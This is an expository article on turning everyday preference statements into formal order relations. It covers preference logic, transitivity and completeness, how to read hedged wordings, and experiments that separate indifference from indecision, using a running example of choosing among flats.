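# Translating informal preference statements into formal order relations

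## What a preference order requires

Translating preference statements into an order means looking for a ranking that agrees with every comparison a person has stated, such as "I'd rather have this one" or "that one is no worse". Economists use such rankings to model choice, developers of decision-support software use them to work out what to recommend, and philosophers study their structure in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces that study back to Aristotle's *Topics* and credits Sören Halldén (1957) and Georg Henrik von Wright (1963) with the first complete systems of preference logic, the logic of "better" and "equally good".

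A preference in this sense is somebody's comparison of two things. "Ash is a nice flat" does not express one, because it compares Ash with nothing. The things under comparison are the options, and they have to exclude one another, as flats do for a person who will rent only one. A statement is a sentence that a person has uttered about their preferences, together with its wording and its source. Take Dana, who is choosing between three flats, Ash, Birch and Cedar, and who says:

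- s1: "I'd rather have Ash than Birch."
- s2: "Birch is at least as good as Cedar."
- s3: "Cedar is no worse than Ash."

No ranking of the flats agrees with all of these statements, although none of them sounds odd. Explaining exactly why requires a few definitions.

### One relation and the others derived from it

Formal treatments usually start with weak preference, written X ≽ Y, which means that X is at least as good as Y. Bouyssou and Vincke (2007), in *Binary relations and preference modelling*, begin by asking the yes-or-no question "is X at least as good as Y?" about every ordered pair of options. The pairs that get a yes make up the relation ≽. Any two different options produce two questions, one in each direction, so four combinations of answers are possible.

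| Is X at least as good as Y? | Is Y at least as good as X? | Relation between X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X: X ≻ Y |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y: Y ≻ X |
| yes | yes | indifference: X ~ Y |
| no | no | incomparability |

Strict preference, the formal counterpart of "better", therefore requires two conditions: X ≻ Y means that X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, encode spoken answers the same way, treating "I prefer x to y" as a yes to x ≽ y and a no to y ≽ x. The second condition is easy to forget, and it causes the whole problem in Dana's case.

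Indifference and incomparability can look the same to an observer, since in both cases the person names neither option as better. A small discount often distinguishes them. If two flats are equally good and one landlord lowers the rent slightly, that flat becomes the better one. If the flats are incomparable, perhaps because one is near work and the other near family, the same discount may not make the cheaper flat better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes two senses of "equally good" that Halldén distinguished. Two things are equal in the positive sense when they compare the same way with everything else, and in the negative sense when neither is better than the other. The negative sense therefore counts incomparable options as equal.

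### Four properties and two kinds of order

Reflexivity means that X ≽ X for every option X. For example, a cup of coffee is at least as good as itself. Nobody asks people to compare an option with itself, so, as Osborne and Rubinstein point out, reflexivity is an assumption rather than something an interviewer could learn from their answers.

Strict preference is asymmetric, so a person who likes tea better than coffee does not also like coffee better than tea. Philosophers usually take this to be part of what "prefer" means. It also follows from the definition above, because X ≻ Y includes "not Y ≽ X", while Y ≻ X includes "Y ≽ X", and these cannot both hold. Bouyssou and Vincke observe that the strict part of any relation is asymmetric. Weak preference is not asymmetric, because it allows ties.

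Transitivity means that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. If someone finds the train at least as good as the bus, and the bus at least as good as driving, they should find the train at least as good as driving.

Transitivity is the property that philosophers argue about most, and people often violate it. In *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, Rubinstein (2012) describes asking students to make 36 comparisons between nine holiday packages. Of the 458 who responded, 57 (12%) had no violations of transitivity, and the median number of intransitive triples was seven. Some of the violations came from wording alone. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris, with the price, hotel and food listed in a different order. Every student called these two equally good, but a quarter of the students violated transitivity when comparing them with a weekend in Rome.

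Other violations look less like slips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the case of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each seems as good as the next, but a person who takes coffee black clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth. (A semiorder, in which one option beats another only if it is better by some fixed threshold, suits cases of this kind.)

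The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a collector strictly prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a preferred stamp. After three swaps, the collector has the original stamp and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start over. The argument assumes that the collector will pay for every swap regardless of what has happened before, which a critic can deny. Donald Davidson instead argued from the meaning of "preferred to". If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring length with numbers could mean, and Davidson held that the same is true of "preferred to".

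Neither argument proves that a person's underlying preferences are transitive. Rubinstein remarks that people confronted with their own intransitive answers tend to be embarrassed and want to change them, which suggests that many people treat transitivity as a standard they meant to meet. This remark probably matters more than either argument for the practical task. The same questionnaire also suggests that anyone who collects a long list of comparisons should expect violations.

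Completeness means that for every pair of options X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. A diner who can take any two dishes on the menu and either name the better one or call it a tie has complete preferences over that menu. Many people don't have complete preferences, and often they don't need them. Someone who knows which of five objects is best has no reason to rank the other four. Some missing comparisons would be resolved in exactly one way if the person thought longer or learned more. Others could be resolved in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. A few may never be resolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who cannot say whether they would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

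A relation that is reflexive and transitive is a partial preorder. If it is also complete, it is a total preorder, which amounts to a ranking from best to worst with ties allowed. Economists usually mean a total preorder when they write "preference relation", and other authors call it a weak order.

A partial preorder arises naturally when a person has several considerations and will not trade one against another. Suppose one flat counts as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on both rent and commute. A flat that is cheaper and closer is then better, while a cheap distant flat and an expensive close one are incomparable. Öztürk, Tsoukiàs and Vincke report in *Preference Modelling* that every partial preorder on a finite set can be defined this way, using a finite number of total preorders and counting one option as at least as good as another exactly when it is ranked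 at least as high in all of them.

Any total preorder on a finite set can also be represented by numerical scores. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by giving the worst options a score of 1, the worst of those remaining a score of 2, and so on until every option has a score. X ≽ Y then holds exactly when X's score is at least as high as Y's.

### What a person said, what it requires, and the order

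The statement s1, "I'd rather have Ash than Birch", is an utterance, meaning the words Dana said on a particular day. Read in the ordinary way, it yields the constraint A ≻ B (writing A, B and C for the flats), which any given order either meets or fails. An order is a relation that specifies, for every ordered pair of flats, whether ≽ holds. The utterance, the constraint and the order can differ in practice. Dana uttered s1 even if Dana misspoke, the constraint may be a misreading of what Dana said, and a set of constraints may fit one order, many or none. Three flats admit 13 total preorders, and A ≻ B holds in five of them, so s1 alone does not determine an order.

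Logicians make the same distinction between a formula, which corresponds to a constraint, and a structure, which corresponds to an order and may or may not satisfy the formula. Halldén and von Wright worked with formulas and rules for manipulating them. Rescher and Van Dalen later supplied structures in which a preference formula is true or false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preference logic.

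The difference matters when someone contradicts themselves. A program might keep a table with one yes-or-no cell for each ordered pair of options and record every statement there as a fact. "A is better than B" puts yes in the cell for (A, B) and no in the cell for (B, A), while "B is better than A" does the opposite. Since each cell holds one value, the program must either overwrite the earlier answer or reject the later one, so it loses one of the two statements. A program that enters only the yes from each statement makes a worse error, because it ends with yes in both cells, which encodes indifference, although nobody said that A and B were equally good.

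The four combinations in the earlier table are the only possible ones, and none of them means "each is better than the other", so a better data-entry routine would not help. Rubinstein excludes that reply and "I have no opinion" from the questionnaire in advance, and acknowledges that limits on legal answers are assumptions of the theory. This does no harm in a textbook about consistent agents, but a program that takes in what real people say cannot control their answers in this way.

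The program can avoid this problem by storing constraints. Its list can hold both A ≻ B from one utterance and B ≻ A from the other. No order relation satisfies both, but the program can detect the conflict and report it while keeping both sentences.

Another remedy is to let the cells hold values besides yes and no. Öztürk and colleagues point out that people asked whether they prefer x to y also reply "I do not know" or "yes and no", and that logics with four truth values can distinguish these replies. In the best-known of these, Belnap–Dunn logic, the values describe the available information rather than truth. As Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2023) explain, this information may support a sentence, contradict it, do both or do neither. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) uses the idea to compare students from three perspectives. The paper treats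 a preference as contradictory, rather than unknown, if one perspective gives an argument for it and another gives an argument against it.

Four-valued cells can represent "A is better than B, and B is better than A", but they would not be enough for Dana. Dana's statements concern three different pairs, so no cell receives conflicting values until somebody applies transitivity. Even then, a cell marked "both" does not show which sentences caused the conflict, unless the program has also kept the list of constraints.

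### Why Dana's statements fit no order

On the plain reading, s1 gives A ≻ B and s2 gives B ≽ C. The third statement, that Cedar is no worse than Ash, gives C ≽ A, because in a total preorder an option that is not worse than another is at least as good. Strung together:

A ≻ B ≽ C ≽ A

By transitivity, B ≽ C and C ≽ A imply B ≽ A. But A ≻ B rules out B ≽ A, so no total preorder satisfies all three constraints. In terms of scores, Ash would need to score higher than Birch, Birch at least as high as Cedar, and Cedar at least as high as Ash, so Ash would have to score higher than itself.

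With so few flats, one can also check every candidate order. Of the 13 total preorders, five satisfy s1. Only two of those, A ≻ B ≻ C and A ≻ B ~ C, also satisfy s2. Both put Ash above Cedar, so neither satisfies s3.

In general, a transitive weak preference has no cycle containing a strict step, so even one strict step in a cycle violates transitivity. The money pump shows why this matters. If Dana will swap a flat, at no charge, for one that is no worse, Dana can go from Ash to Cedar and from Cedar to Birch for nothing. Because Dana strictly prefers Ash to Birch, Dana will then pay to get Ash back, and ends up with the same flat and less money.

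The proof did not use completeness once the constraints were in place, so no partial preorder satisfies A ≻ B, B ≽ C and C ≽ A either, even though it may leave some flats incomparable. Any two of the statements are consistent, however. Without s1 the flats could all be tied, without s2 the order C ≻ A ≻ B works, and without s3 the order A ≻ B ≻ C works. The three statements therefore form a conflict, which is a set that no order of the chosen kind satisfies but that becomes consistent when any one member is removed. Larger collections of statements need a general test, but the reasoning is the same.

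If Dana had said only that Ash is at least as good as Birch, the chain would be A ≽ B ≽ C ≽ A. By transitivity, B ≽ C and C ≽ A give B ≽ A, which together with A ≽ B makes Ash and Birch equally good. Similarly, C ≽ A and A ≽ B give C ≽ B, so Birch and Cedar are equally good. Ash and Cedar are then equally good by transitivity of indifference. Only one of the 13 total preorders satisfies the chain, the one in which all three flats are tied. The original s1 leaves no order at all only because "I'd rather" also rules out Birch being at least as good as Ash.

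## Deciding which relation a sentence asserts

Dana's statements conflict only if "I'd rather" expresses strict preference. The reading of one sentence can therefore determine whether a translation succeeds, and many everyday sentences about preference have more than one reasonable reading.

A formula rules out some of the four possible relations between two options. A ≻ B leaves only one open, that A is better. A ≽ B leaves two, since A may be better or equal. "Not B ≻ A" leaves three, because it rules out only that B is better. One formula is stronger than another if it rules out everything the other does and more. The table gives the strongest and weakest formulas that a careful listener could defend for each of some common wordings.

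| What the person says | Strongest defensible formula | Weakest defensible formula |
|---|---|---|
| "I prefer A to B" | A ≻ B | A ≻ B if volunteered; not B ≻ A if the person had to name one |
| "A is as good as B" | A ~ B | A ≽ B |
| "A is at least as good as B" | A ≽ B | A ≽ B |
| "A is no worse than B" | A ~ B | not B ≻ A |
| "I don't prefer A to B" | B ≽ A | not A ≻ B |
| "I don't mind" | A ~ B | no constraint |
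| "They're about the same" | A ~ B | no constraint on ≽, only that any difference is small |
| "I can't decide" | A and B are incomparable | no constraint |
| "A, I suppose" | A ≻ B | not B ≻ A |

The weakest reading of "I prefer A to B" depends on what prompted it. Someone who volunteers it means that A is better, but someone answering "A or B?" may only be picking one, which shows at most that they do not think B is better. "A, I suppose" nearly always answers such a question, and the hedge suggests that the person would have given a different answer if one had been available.

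"I don't mind" can report a real tie, but a guest offered tea or coffee may also say it to avoid being a nuisance. "I can't decide" may mean that the person has no way of comparing the options, or only that they haven't finished thinking and may still discover a definite preference.

### Negated preferences

"I don't prefer A to B" can be translated as B ≽ A when the preference relation is a total preorder. Denying A ≻ B means that either A ≽ B fails or B ≽ A holds. If A ≽ B fails, completeness requires B ≽ A, so B ≽ A holds in both cases.

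Without completeness, "A is not preferred to B" does not imply B ≽ A, because A ≽ B and B ≽ A can both fail. Someone who says "I don't prefer the teaching job (A) to the law job (B)" may find the law job better, find the two equally good, or be unable to compare them. B ≽ A covers only the first two cases, so a program that stores the sentence as B ≽ A adds the claim that the person can compare the jobs.

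The same gap affects "no worse than". Saying that the law job is no worse than the teaching job denies that the teaching job is better. It implies that the law job is "at least as good" only if the person can compare the two. If the person adds "and I don't prefer the law job either", they may be indifferent between the jobs or find them incomparable, and no further denial of a preference can distinguish these cases.

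### How hearers strengthen "as good as"

Linguists call sentences such as "Ash is as good as Birch" equatives. Rett's *Equatives, measure phrases and NPIs* describes the standard account, in which an equative literally means "at least as" and hearers derive the "exactly" reading when they need it. Rett's *On the local calculation of manner implicatures* illustrates the two readings with "Ai is as short as Bo". A speaker can continue with "in fact, she's shorter" (the "at least" reading) or conclude that both are 5'3" (the "exactly" reading).

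The hearer reasons roughly as follows. The speaker literally said that A ≽ B. "Better than" is just as short and more informative, so a cooperative speaker who thought A better would have said that instead. The hearer concludes that the speaker was not in a position to say it. If the speaker has a settled view of the two flats, then A is not better, which together with A ≽ B gives A ~ B. This kind of inference, drawn from a speaker's not using a stronger term, is called a scalar implicature. Unlike the literal meaning, it can be cancelled without contradiction, as it is by "in fact, she's shorter".

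The lower limit is much firmer. In another of Rett's examples, "The kids dove as deep as their parents" is acceptable if the parents dived 10 metres and the children 15, but not the other way round. A program can therefore rely on A ≽ B for "as good as", but should treat A ~ B as a guess that the speaker would have said "better" if A were better.

Adding "at least" usually blocks the guess, because the speaker has left room for "better". An advertisement for a flat with at least two bedrooms does not suggest that there aren't three. The hearer may infer from "at least as good" that the speaker hasn't settled whether A is better or merely equal, so the table has A ≽ B in both columns. Paraphrases need some care, though, because "at least" and "more than" do not behave alike in English even when they allow the same numbers, as Geurts and Nouwen (2007) show in *At Least et al*. For many speakers,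 "at least two people, namely Jack and Jill" is more natural than "more than one person, namely Jack and Jill".

A reader may make the same guess about "no worse than" as about "as good as", because the speaker again could have said "better" but didn't. The literal meaning of "no worse than" is weaker, so the two columns differ more than they do for "as good as".

### Why "about the same" need not mean a tie

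The word "about" signals an approximation. A tenant may call two flats about the same at rents of £900 and £905 and still take the cheaper one if nothing else separates them, because the tenant strictly preferred it all along, but by too little to mention.

Small differences also add up, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the 1,000 cups of coffee. The drinker could truthfully call each cup about the same as the next, but if a program recorded these judgements as ~, transitivity would make the first and last cups equally good. In a language that has only ≽, the cautious course is to keep an "about the same" sentence without deriving a constraint from it.

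### Separating indifference from indecision in the laboratory

In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) tested whether people's choices reveal the difference between "equally good" and "I can't compare them". In an experiment at the University of St Andrews, 282 participants each saw 50 menus of two, three or four options, drawn from six pairs of £10 gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop and restaurants. Half had to choose something from every menu (forced choice), while the other half could also answer "I'm not choosing now" (free choice). Both groups could select several options from the same menu, which was the main novelty of the design.

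Payments gave people a reason to answer carefully. Everyone started with £2.40, and at the end one randomly drawn menu determined what they received. A participant who had selected some of its options could take any one of those and keep the full £2.40. Switching to an option they had not selected reduced the cash to £1.20, and having postponed the choice reduced it to £2.10. Anyone who had selected the whole menu received a random item from it. Selecting everything was therefore risky for anyone who thought some options were worse, and postponing wasted 30 pence for anyone who already knew what they wanted.

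Gerasimou compared each person's choices with three models:

- Utility maximization: the person has a total preorder and selects all the best options on the menu.
- Undominated choice: the person has a partial preorder with some incomparable pairs, and selects every option that nothing else on the menu beats.
- Dominant choice: the person has a partial preorder of the same kind, selects the options that are at least as good as everything else on the menu, and postpones if there are none.

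Under dominant choice, indifference and indecision lead to different selections. If two options are equally good, the person selects both or neither whenever both are available. If they are incomparable, the person never selects either when both are available. Undominated choice gives a less reliable test. Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed in 2006 that a person is indecisive between A and B if they select A and reject B on one menu but select B from another menu that also contains A. However, Gerasimou points out that someone with incomparable pairs but no ties could make the same choices as someone with both incomparable pairs and ties.

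To fit the models, a program went through every order that each model allows. There are 4,683 total preorders on six options and 209,527 partial preorders. For each order the program worked out the predicted selection on every menu and compared it with the actual one, using the formula

mismatch = 1 − (options in both selections) / (options in either selection)

Suppose an order predicts that a participant will select the bookshop pair and the coffee pair. Selecting exactly those two gives a mismatch of 0, selecting only the bookshop pair gives ½, and selecting only some third pair gives 1. The order's score is the sum of its mismatches over all 50 menus, and the order with the lowest score is the best estimate of the person's preferences. Gerasimou counted a person's choices as explained if that score was 5 or less, a tenth of the maximum. Simulated participants who chose at random never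 scored below 13.9.

Nine people had postponed every choice or selected everything every time, so Gerasimou left them out. The other 273 divided as follows.

| Best-fitting model | Forced choice (138 people) | Free choice (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximization | 61 (44%) | 30 (22%) |
| Undominated choice | 16 (12%) | 7 (5%) |
| Dominant choice | 0 | 37 (27%) |
| No model within the limit | 61 (44%) | 61 (45%) |

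According to the summary Gerasimou (2026) published with the data, utility maximization best explains 33% of participants across both groups, and the two models with incomplete preferences best explain 22%. Among the people whom some model explained, about four in five had at least one tie in their estimated preferences, and 30 of the 37 people in the dominant-choice group had both ties and incomparable pairs. A translator that assumes every preference is strict, or that every missing preference is a tie, would misdescribe many of these people.

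Any one person's label is less reliable. When Gerasimou split each person's choices into two halves, only 15 of the 74 people in the free-choice group whose choices a model explained had the same best model in both halves and overall. Another 17 moved from a model with incomplete preferences to utility maximization, perhaps because they worked out what they wanted as they chose. This fits the weaker reading of "I can't decide", that the person has not decided yet.

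### What forced choice hides

Nobody in the forced-choice group fits dominant choice, because nobody there could postpone. The share of apparent utility maximizers was twice as high as in the free-choice group. On menus of two options, people with free choice postponed 12% of the time, selected one option 75% of the time and selected both 14% of the time. People with forced choice selected one option 84% of the time and both 16% of the time. If the groups were otherwise alike, about three quarters of the missing postponements became apparent strict preferences and the rest became apparent ties. This estimate is rough because the two groups took part on different dates, but it suggests that undecided people mostly appear to prefer one option when a question has only two buttons.

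Forced answers are also less consistent. In Gerasimou's experiment, 13% of the free-choice group made perfectly consistent choices on the menus where they chose something, against 4% of the forced-choice group. Gerasimou also simulated random choosers facing only the menus on which each participant had chosen. Practically none were perfectly consistent, so the difference isn't explained by the fact that people who postpone make fewer choices and therefore have fewer chances to contradict themselves.

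Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues had already found the same effect in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), in an experiment where people could select only one option per menu. They also found some evidence that the gap narrowed as the forced-choice participants learned their own preferences. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) connects these results with Luce and Raiffa's 1957 suggestion that intransitive choices often arise when people make themselves choose between options they cannot compare. Some of the cycles in a person's statements may therefore arise because the questions force a choice.

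*Indecision Modeling* (2020) proposes that an undecided person who must give a strict answer either keeps reconsidering until one comes up or chooses at random. Reconsidering favours whichever option the person leans towards, so the answer carries some information about their preference, while a random answer carries none. A form that records only the chosen option doesn't show which process produced it.

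The loss can also affect group decisions. Gerasimou imagines three neighbours choosing between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, and Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each has to name one project, Basel and Cora may both happen to say "playground", which wins by two votes to one. Anna is worse off than if the trees had won, and nobody is better off. If Basel and Cora could each name both projects, the trees would win.

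Recording "I can't decide" as its own kind of answer can help, even when people do not explain their indecision and the answer puts no constraint on the order. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish conflict, as in choosing between saving one's mother and saving 1,000 strangers, from indifference, as in choosing between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag. In their simulations, a learning program needed considerably fewer questions when the simulated people could report being undecided, even when a single answer covered both conflict and indifference.

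### Committing to the strongest reading or recording the weakest

A program that always takes the strongest reading gets a fuller ranking from fewer sentences, but it tends to report false conflicts. If a person says "Ash is as good as Birch, in fact better", the program stores A ~ B from the first half and A ≻ B from the second, then reports that an ordinary sentence contradicts itself.

A less obvious case arises when a person prefers neither of the two jobs to the other. A £500 rise makes the teaching job better than it was, but the person still has no preference between it and the law job. If the program reads each lack of preference as a tie, the law job equals the teaching job both with and without the rise, which contradicts the preference for the rise. The weakest readings avoid this conflict because they allow the law job to be incomparable with both versions. Philosophers use cases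 like this, which are another form of the discount test, to argue that preferences can be incomplete. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. The pattern of answers alone therefore doesn't prove that the jobs are incomparable, but it shows that reading them as tied was a mistake.

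Always recording the weakest reading avoids false conflicts but loses information. Suppose somebody who must choose one option from each pair picks the train over the bus and the bus over driving. The strongest readings of these choices imply that the train is better than driving. The weakest readings say only that the bus is not better than the train and that driving is not better than the bus. Both weak statements hold in a partial preorder where driving is better than the train and the bus is incomparable with both.

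The cautious policy becomes useless if a program never records a strict preference. An order in which all options tie satisfies every formula of the form X ≽ Y, X ~ Y or "not X ≻ Y", so the program will never find a conflict or have grounds for recommending one option over another.

If the program has kept the original wording, it can test both the strongest and the weakest readings for consistency. The strongest formula for a sentence always implies the weakest, so if the weakest readings conflict, every other choice of readings from the table conflicts too. If the strongest readings are consistent, so are the weakest. The choice of reading affects consistency only when the strongest readings conflict and the weakest don't.

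In Dana's case, s2 has one reading, B ≽ C. But s3, "Cedar is no worse than Ash", could mean C ~ A, C ≽ A, or only "not A ≻ C". If s1 is strict, A ≻ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≻ C, even in an order that allows incomparable flats. This contradicts all three readings of s3, so the choice between them makes no difference.

Whether the statements conflict depends on how s1 is read. If Dana volunteered "I'd rather have Ash than Birch", s1 is strict and the statements conflict. If Dana was answering "Ash or Birch?" with no third answer available, the weakest reading is "not B ≻ A", and three partial preorders fit all the statements. In one, the three flats tie. In the other two, Ash is incomparable with both Birch and Cedar, and Birch is better than Cedar in one and equal to it in the other.

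## Translating statements about kinds of things

Each of Dana's remarks about Ash, Birch and Cedar concerns one pair of flats. The statement "I prefer a garden" compares two kinds of flat, so it can constrain many pairs at once. Domshlak and Joachims (2012), in *Unstructuring User Preferences*, observe that most everyday preference statements are general in this way. Such a statement mentions only a few of the features that distinguish the options, so it doesn't specify which complete options the speaker is comparing. Philosophers and computer scientists have never agreed on how to determine which ones are meant.

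A translator has to work with general statements because there are too many pairs of outcomes to ask about one by one. An outcome is an option described by the value of every feature. If ten yes-or-no features describe a flat, there are 1,024 possible outcomes and more than half a million pairs. To interpret general statements, the translator has to extend an order on single outcomes to sets of outcomes, which logicians call the lifting problem.

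### Four readings of one example

Suppose Dana starts looking beyond the first three flats and says:

- s4: "I prefer a garden to none."
- s5: "I prefer the centre to the outskirts."

If garden and location are the only features, there are four outcomes: GC (garden, centre), GO (garden, outskirts), BC (bare, meaning no garden, in the centre) and BO (bare, outskirts). At least four readings of s4 are possible:

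- Every against every: any flat with a garden is better than any flat without one.
- Ceteris paribus, or "other things being equal": a flat with a garden is better than a flat without one if the two agree on every other feature.
- Best against best, or optimistic: the best flat with a garden is better than the best flat without one.
- Worst against worst, or pessimistic: the worst flat with a garden is better than the worst flat without one.

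Four outcomes admit 75 total preorders. The table gives the requirements under each reading and the number of orders that remain.

| Reading | s4 requires | s5 requires | Orders satisfying s4 | Orders satisfying both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every against every | GC and GO both above BC and BO | GC and BC both above GO and BO | 9 | 0 |
| Ceteris paribus | GC ≻ BC and GO ≻ BO | GC ≻ GO and BC ≻ BO | 13 | 3 |
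| Best against best | better of GC, GO ≻ better of BC, BO | better of GC, BC ≻ better of GO, BO | 29 | 13 |
| Worst against worst | worse of GC, GO ≻ worse of BC, BO | worse of GC, BC ≻ worse of GO, BO | 29 | 13 |

Under the every-against-every reading, s4 ranks a garden in the outskirts above no garden in the centre (GO ≻ BC), and s5 ranks them the other way round (BC ≻ GO), so the two statements contradict each other, although few people would hear them that way. Patel (2016), in *Preference Handling in Decision-Making Problems*, gives an example with the same structure, about a student who prefers London to Paris and a highly ranked university to a lower-ranked one.

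The ceteris paribus reading puts GC first and BO last, with GO and BC between them in either order or tied. The optimistic reading requires only that GC be the single best outcome. The other three can come in any order, so BO can even be better than both GO and BC. The pessimistic reading requires only that BO be the single worst outcome, and GC, GO and BC can come in any order.

Every order that satisfies s4 under the every-against-every reading also satisfies it under the other three. The ceteris paribus reading implies the optimistic and pessimistic ones if every combination of features is possible. Adding a garden to the best flat without one produces a better flat, so the best flat with a garden must also be better than the best flat without one. A similar argument works for the worst flats.

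Patel also defines an "opportunistic" reading, which requires only that some flat with a garden be better than some flat without one. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2008), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, list eight ways of comparing two sets using "every" and "some", and Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Reasoning With Various Kinds of Preferences*, distinguish sixteen kinds of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Shi and Sun (2021) on an ordering that combines best-against-best with worst-against-worst. For s4 and s5 together, a strict version of this combination allows the same three orders as the ceteris paribus reading. For s4 alone, it also allows GC ≻ BO ≻ GO ≻ BC, in which adding a garden makes a flat in the outskirts worse.

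### Halldén, von Wright and Hansson

A flat can't both have and lack a garden, but people also compare kinds that overlap. "I'd rather have a garden than live in the centre" seems to compare flats with gardens to central flats, and GC is both. In 1957, Halldén solved this by comparing the first kind without the second to the second without the first. The sentence then means GO ≻ BC, which orders the pair that s4 and s5 leave open when read ceteris paribus. Patel calls this an importance statement because it compares values of two different features, but translates it like any other preference.

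Von Wright adopted Halldén's rule in 1963 and defended it by considering what a person would do in each possible situation. Someone who prefers p to q and has both would rather lose q than p. If they have neither, they would rather gain p alone than q alone. If they have only p, they would not swap it for q, and if they have only q, they would swap it for p. In each case, the person compares p without q to q without p.

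Von Wright also added a principle called amplification: if p is better than q, then p is better than q whether a third thing r is present in both cases or absent from both. Van Benthem and colleagues illustrate it with rainwear. Someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella might still choose an umbrella and boots over a raincoat without boots. This choice is not a counterexample, because amplification applies only when the person has boots with both options or with neither.

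Amplifying s4 and s5 produces the four comparisons in the ceteris paribus row of the table. By transitivity, they imply that GC is better than BO. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy demonstrates von Wright's decision procedure on a formula with the same structure. Von Wright supplied no models, so his intended meaning is partly a matter of interpretation. Van Benthem and colleagues argue that he intended an every-against-every comparison within each group of outcomes that agree on everything else.

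Von Wright also has a rule for "or". If somebody prefers flying to taking a bus or a train, they prefer flying to each of them. The rule works on the other side too, so "I'd rather take a bus or a train than walk" makes both better than walking. The optimistic reading breaks this second half of the rule, because it counts the statement as true if the train is better than walking, however bad the bus is.

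Halldén's rule fails when one description implies the other. Sven Ove Hansson's example is a preference for working hard and earning a lot of money over working hard. Nobody can do the first without doing the second, so the rule leaves the first side of the comparison empty. In 1989, Hansson proposed removing the overlap from a side only if something remains. "Working hard and earning a lot" then stays as it is, "working hard" becomes "working hard without earning a lot", and the sentence means what a listener would take it to mean.

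It is also difficult to decide which other things have to be equal. Von Wright kept fixed every elementary proposition that the sentence doesn't mention, while Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) kept fixed those that don't affect whether either description is true. The two rules give different results for "a garden, with or without a lift", which mentions lifts but whose truth doesn't depend on them. The flats being compared can differ in whether they have a lift under von Wright's rule, but not under the later one.

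Both rules have problems when features depend on each other. Suppose every flat with a garden is on the ground floor and every flat without one is higher up. Then no two flats on the same floor differ in whether they have a garden, so s4 compares nothing and every order satisfies it. Hansson's later account (2001) can avoid this by comparing the most similar pairs available, for example a ground-floor flat with a garden and a first-floor flat without one that matches it in other respects. But this requires a measure of similarity, which the speaker hasn't supplied.

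"Other things being equal" also differs from "other things being normal". A person who generally prefers red wine to white doesn't prefer poisoned red to safe white, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Both readings exclude that comparison, the equality reading because only one glass contains poison and the normality reading because wine isn't normally poisoned. When an unusual condition affects both options, such as poison in both glasses, only the equality reading still applies the preference.

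### A logic that states what stays fixed

Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010), in *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back*, make the fixed features part of the formula. Their basic strict statement is

α ▷ β ‖ F

where α and β describe outcomes and F is a set of formulas. A total preorder ≽ satisfies it if ω ≻ ω′ for all outcomes ω and ω′ such that α is true of ω, β is true of ω′, and the two outcomes agree on every formula in F. The non-strict statement α ⊵ β ‖ F has the same definition with ω ≽ ω′ in place of ω ≻ ω′. An extra formula, which the authors call the integrity constraint, excludes impossible outcomes, such as a flat in two places at once.

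Here g means "has a garden" and c means "is in the centre". Under the every-against-every reading, s4 is g ▷ ¬g ‖ ∅, where ∅ is the empty set. Under the ceteris paribus reading, it is g ▷ ¬g ‖ {c}. Bienvenu and colleagues abbreviate the second kind as ‖ CP, which keeps fixed every elementary proposition that appears in neither α nor β.

The logic compares α with β directly, so the translator removes any overlap between them. "I prefer an ice-cream to a piece of cake" becomes i ∧ ¬c ▷ ¬i ∧ c ‖ CP, where i stands for ice-cream and c now stands for cake. Strict statements require this step because an outcome with both ice-cream and cake would otherwise satisfy both descriptions and agree with itself on everything else, so it would have to be better than itself.

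Strictness matters as much here as it does for single flats. If Dana means s4 and s5 only as "at least as good", the every-against-every reading gives GO ≽ BC and BC ≽ GO. These no longer conflict, but they make the two outcomes tie, which Dana never said. Expressing indifference also requires non-strict statements. If g ⊵ ¬g ‖ {c} and ¬g ⊵ g ‖ {c} both hold, a garden never makes a difference.

An attitude between these is that a garden never makes a flat worse and sometimes makes it better. One can express this by asserting g ⊵ ¬g ‖ {c} and denying ¬g ⊵ g ‖ {c}. *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) provides separate non-strict, weakly strict and fully strict forms for its statements.

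Denying that gardens are better, other things being equal, means only that at least one flat with a garden is no better than its counterpart without one. A garden could still improve other flats. Translating "I don't prefer a garden" therefore requires deciding whether the speaker is denying a general rule or asserting a general lack of preference, in addition to the decisions about negation that single options already require.

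No single statement of the form α ▷ β ‖ F expresses the optimistic or pessimistic reading of s4, but a combination can. The optimistic reading is

(g ∧ c ▷ ¬g ‖ ∅) ∨ (g ∧ ¬c ▷ ¬g ‖ ∅)

which says that GC is better than every flat without a garden, or GO is. With more features, the list of alternatives grows quickly.

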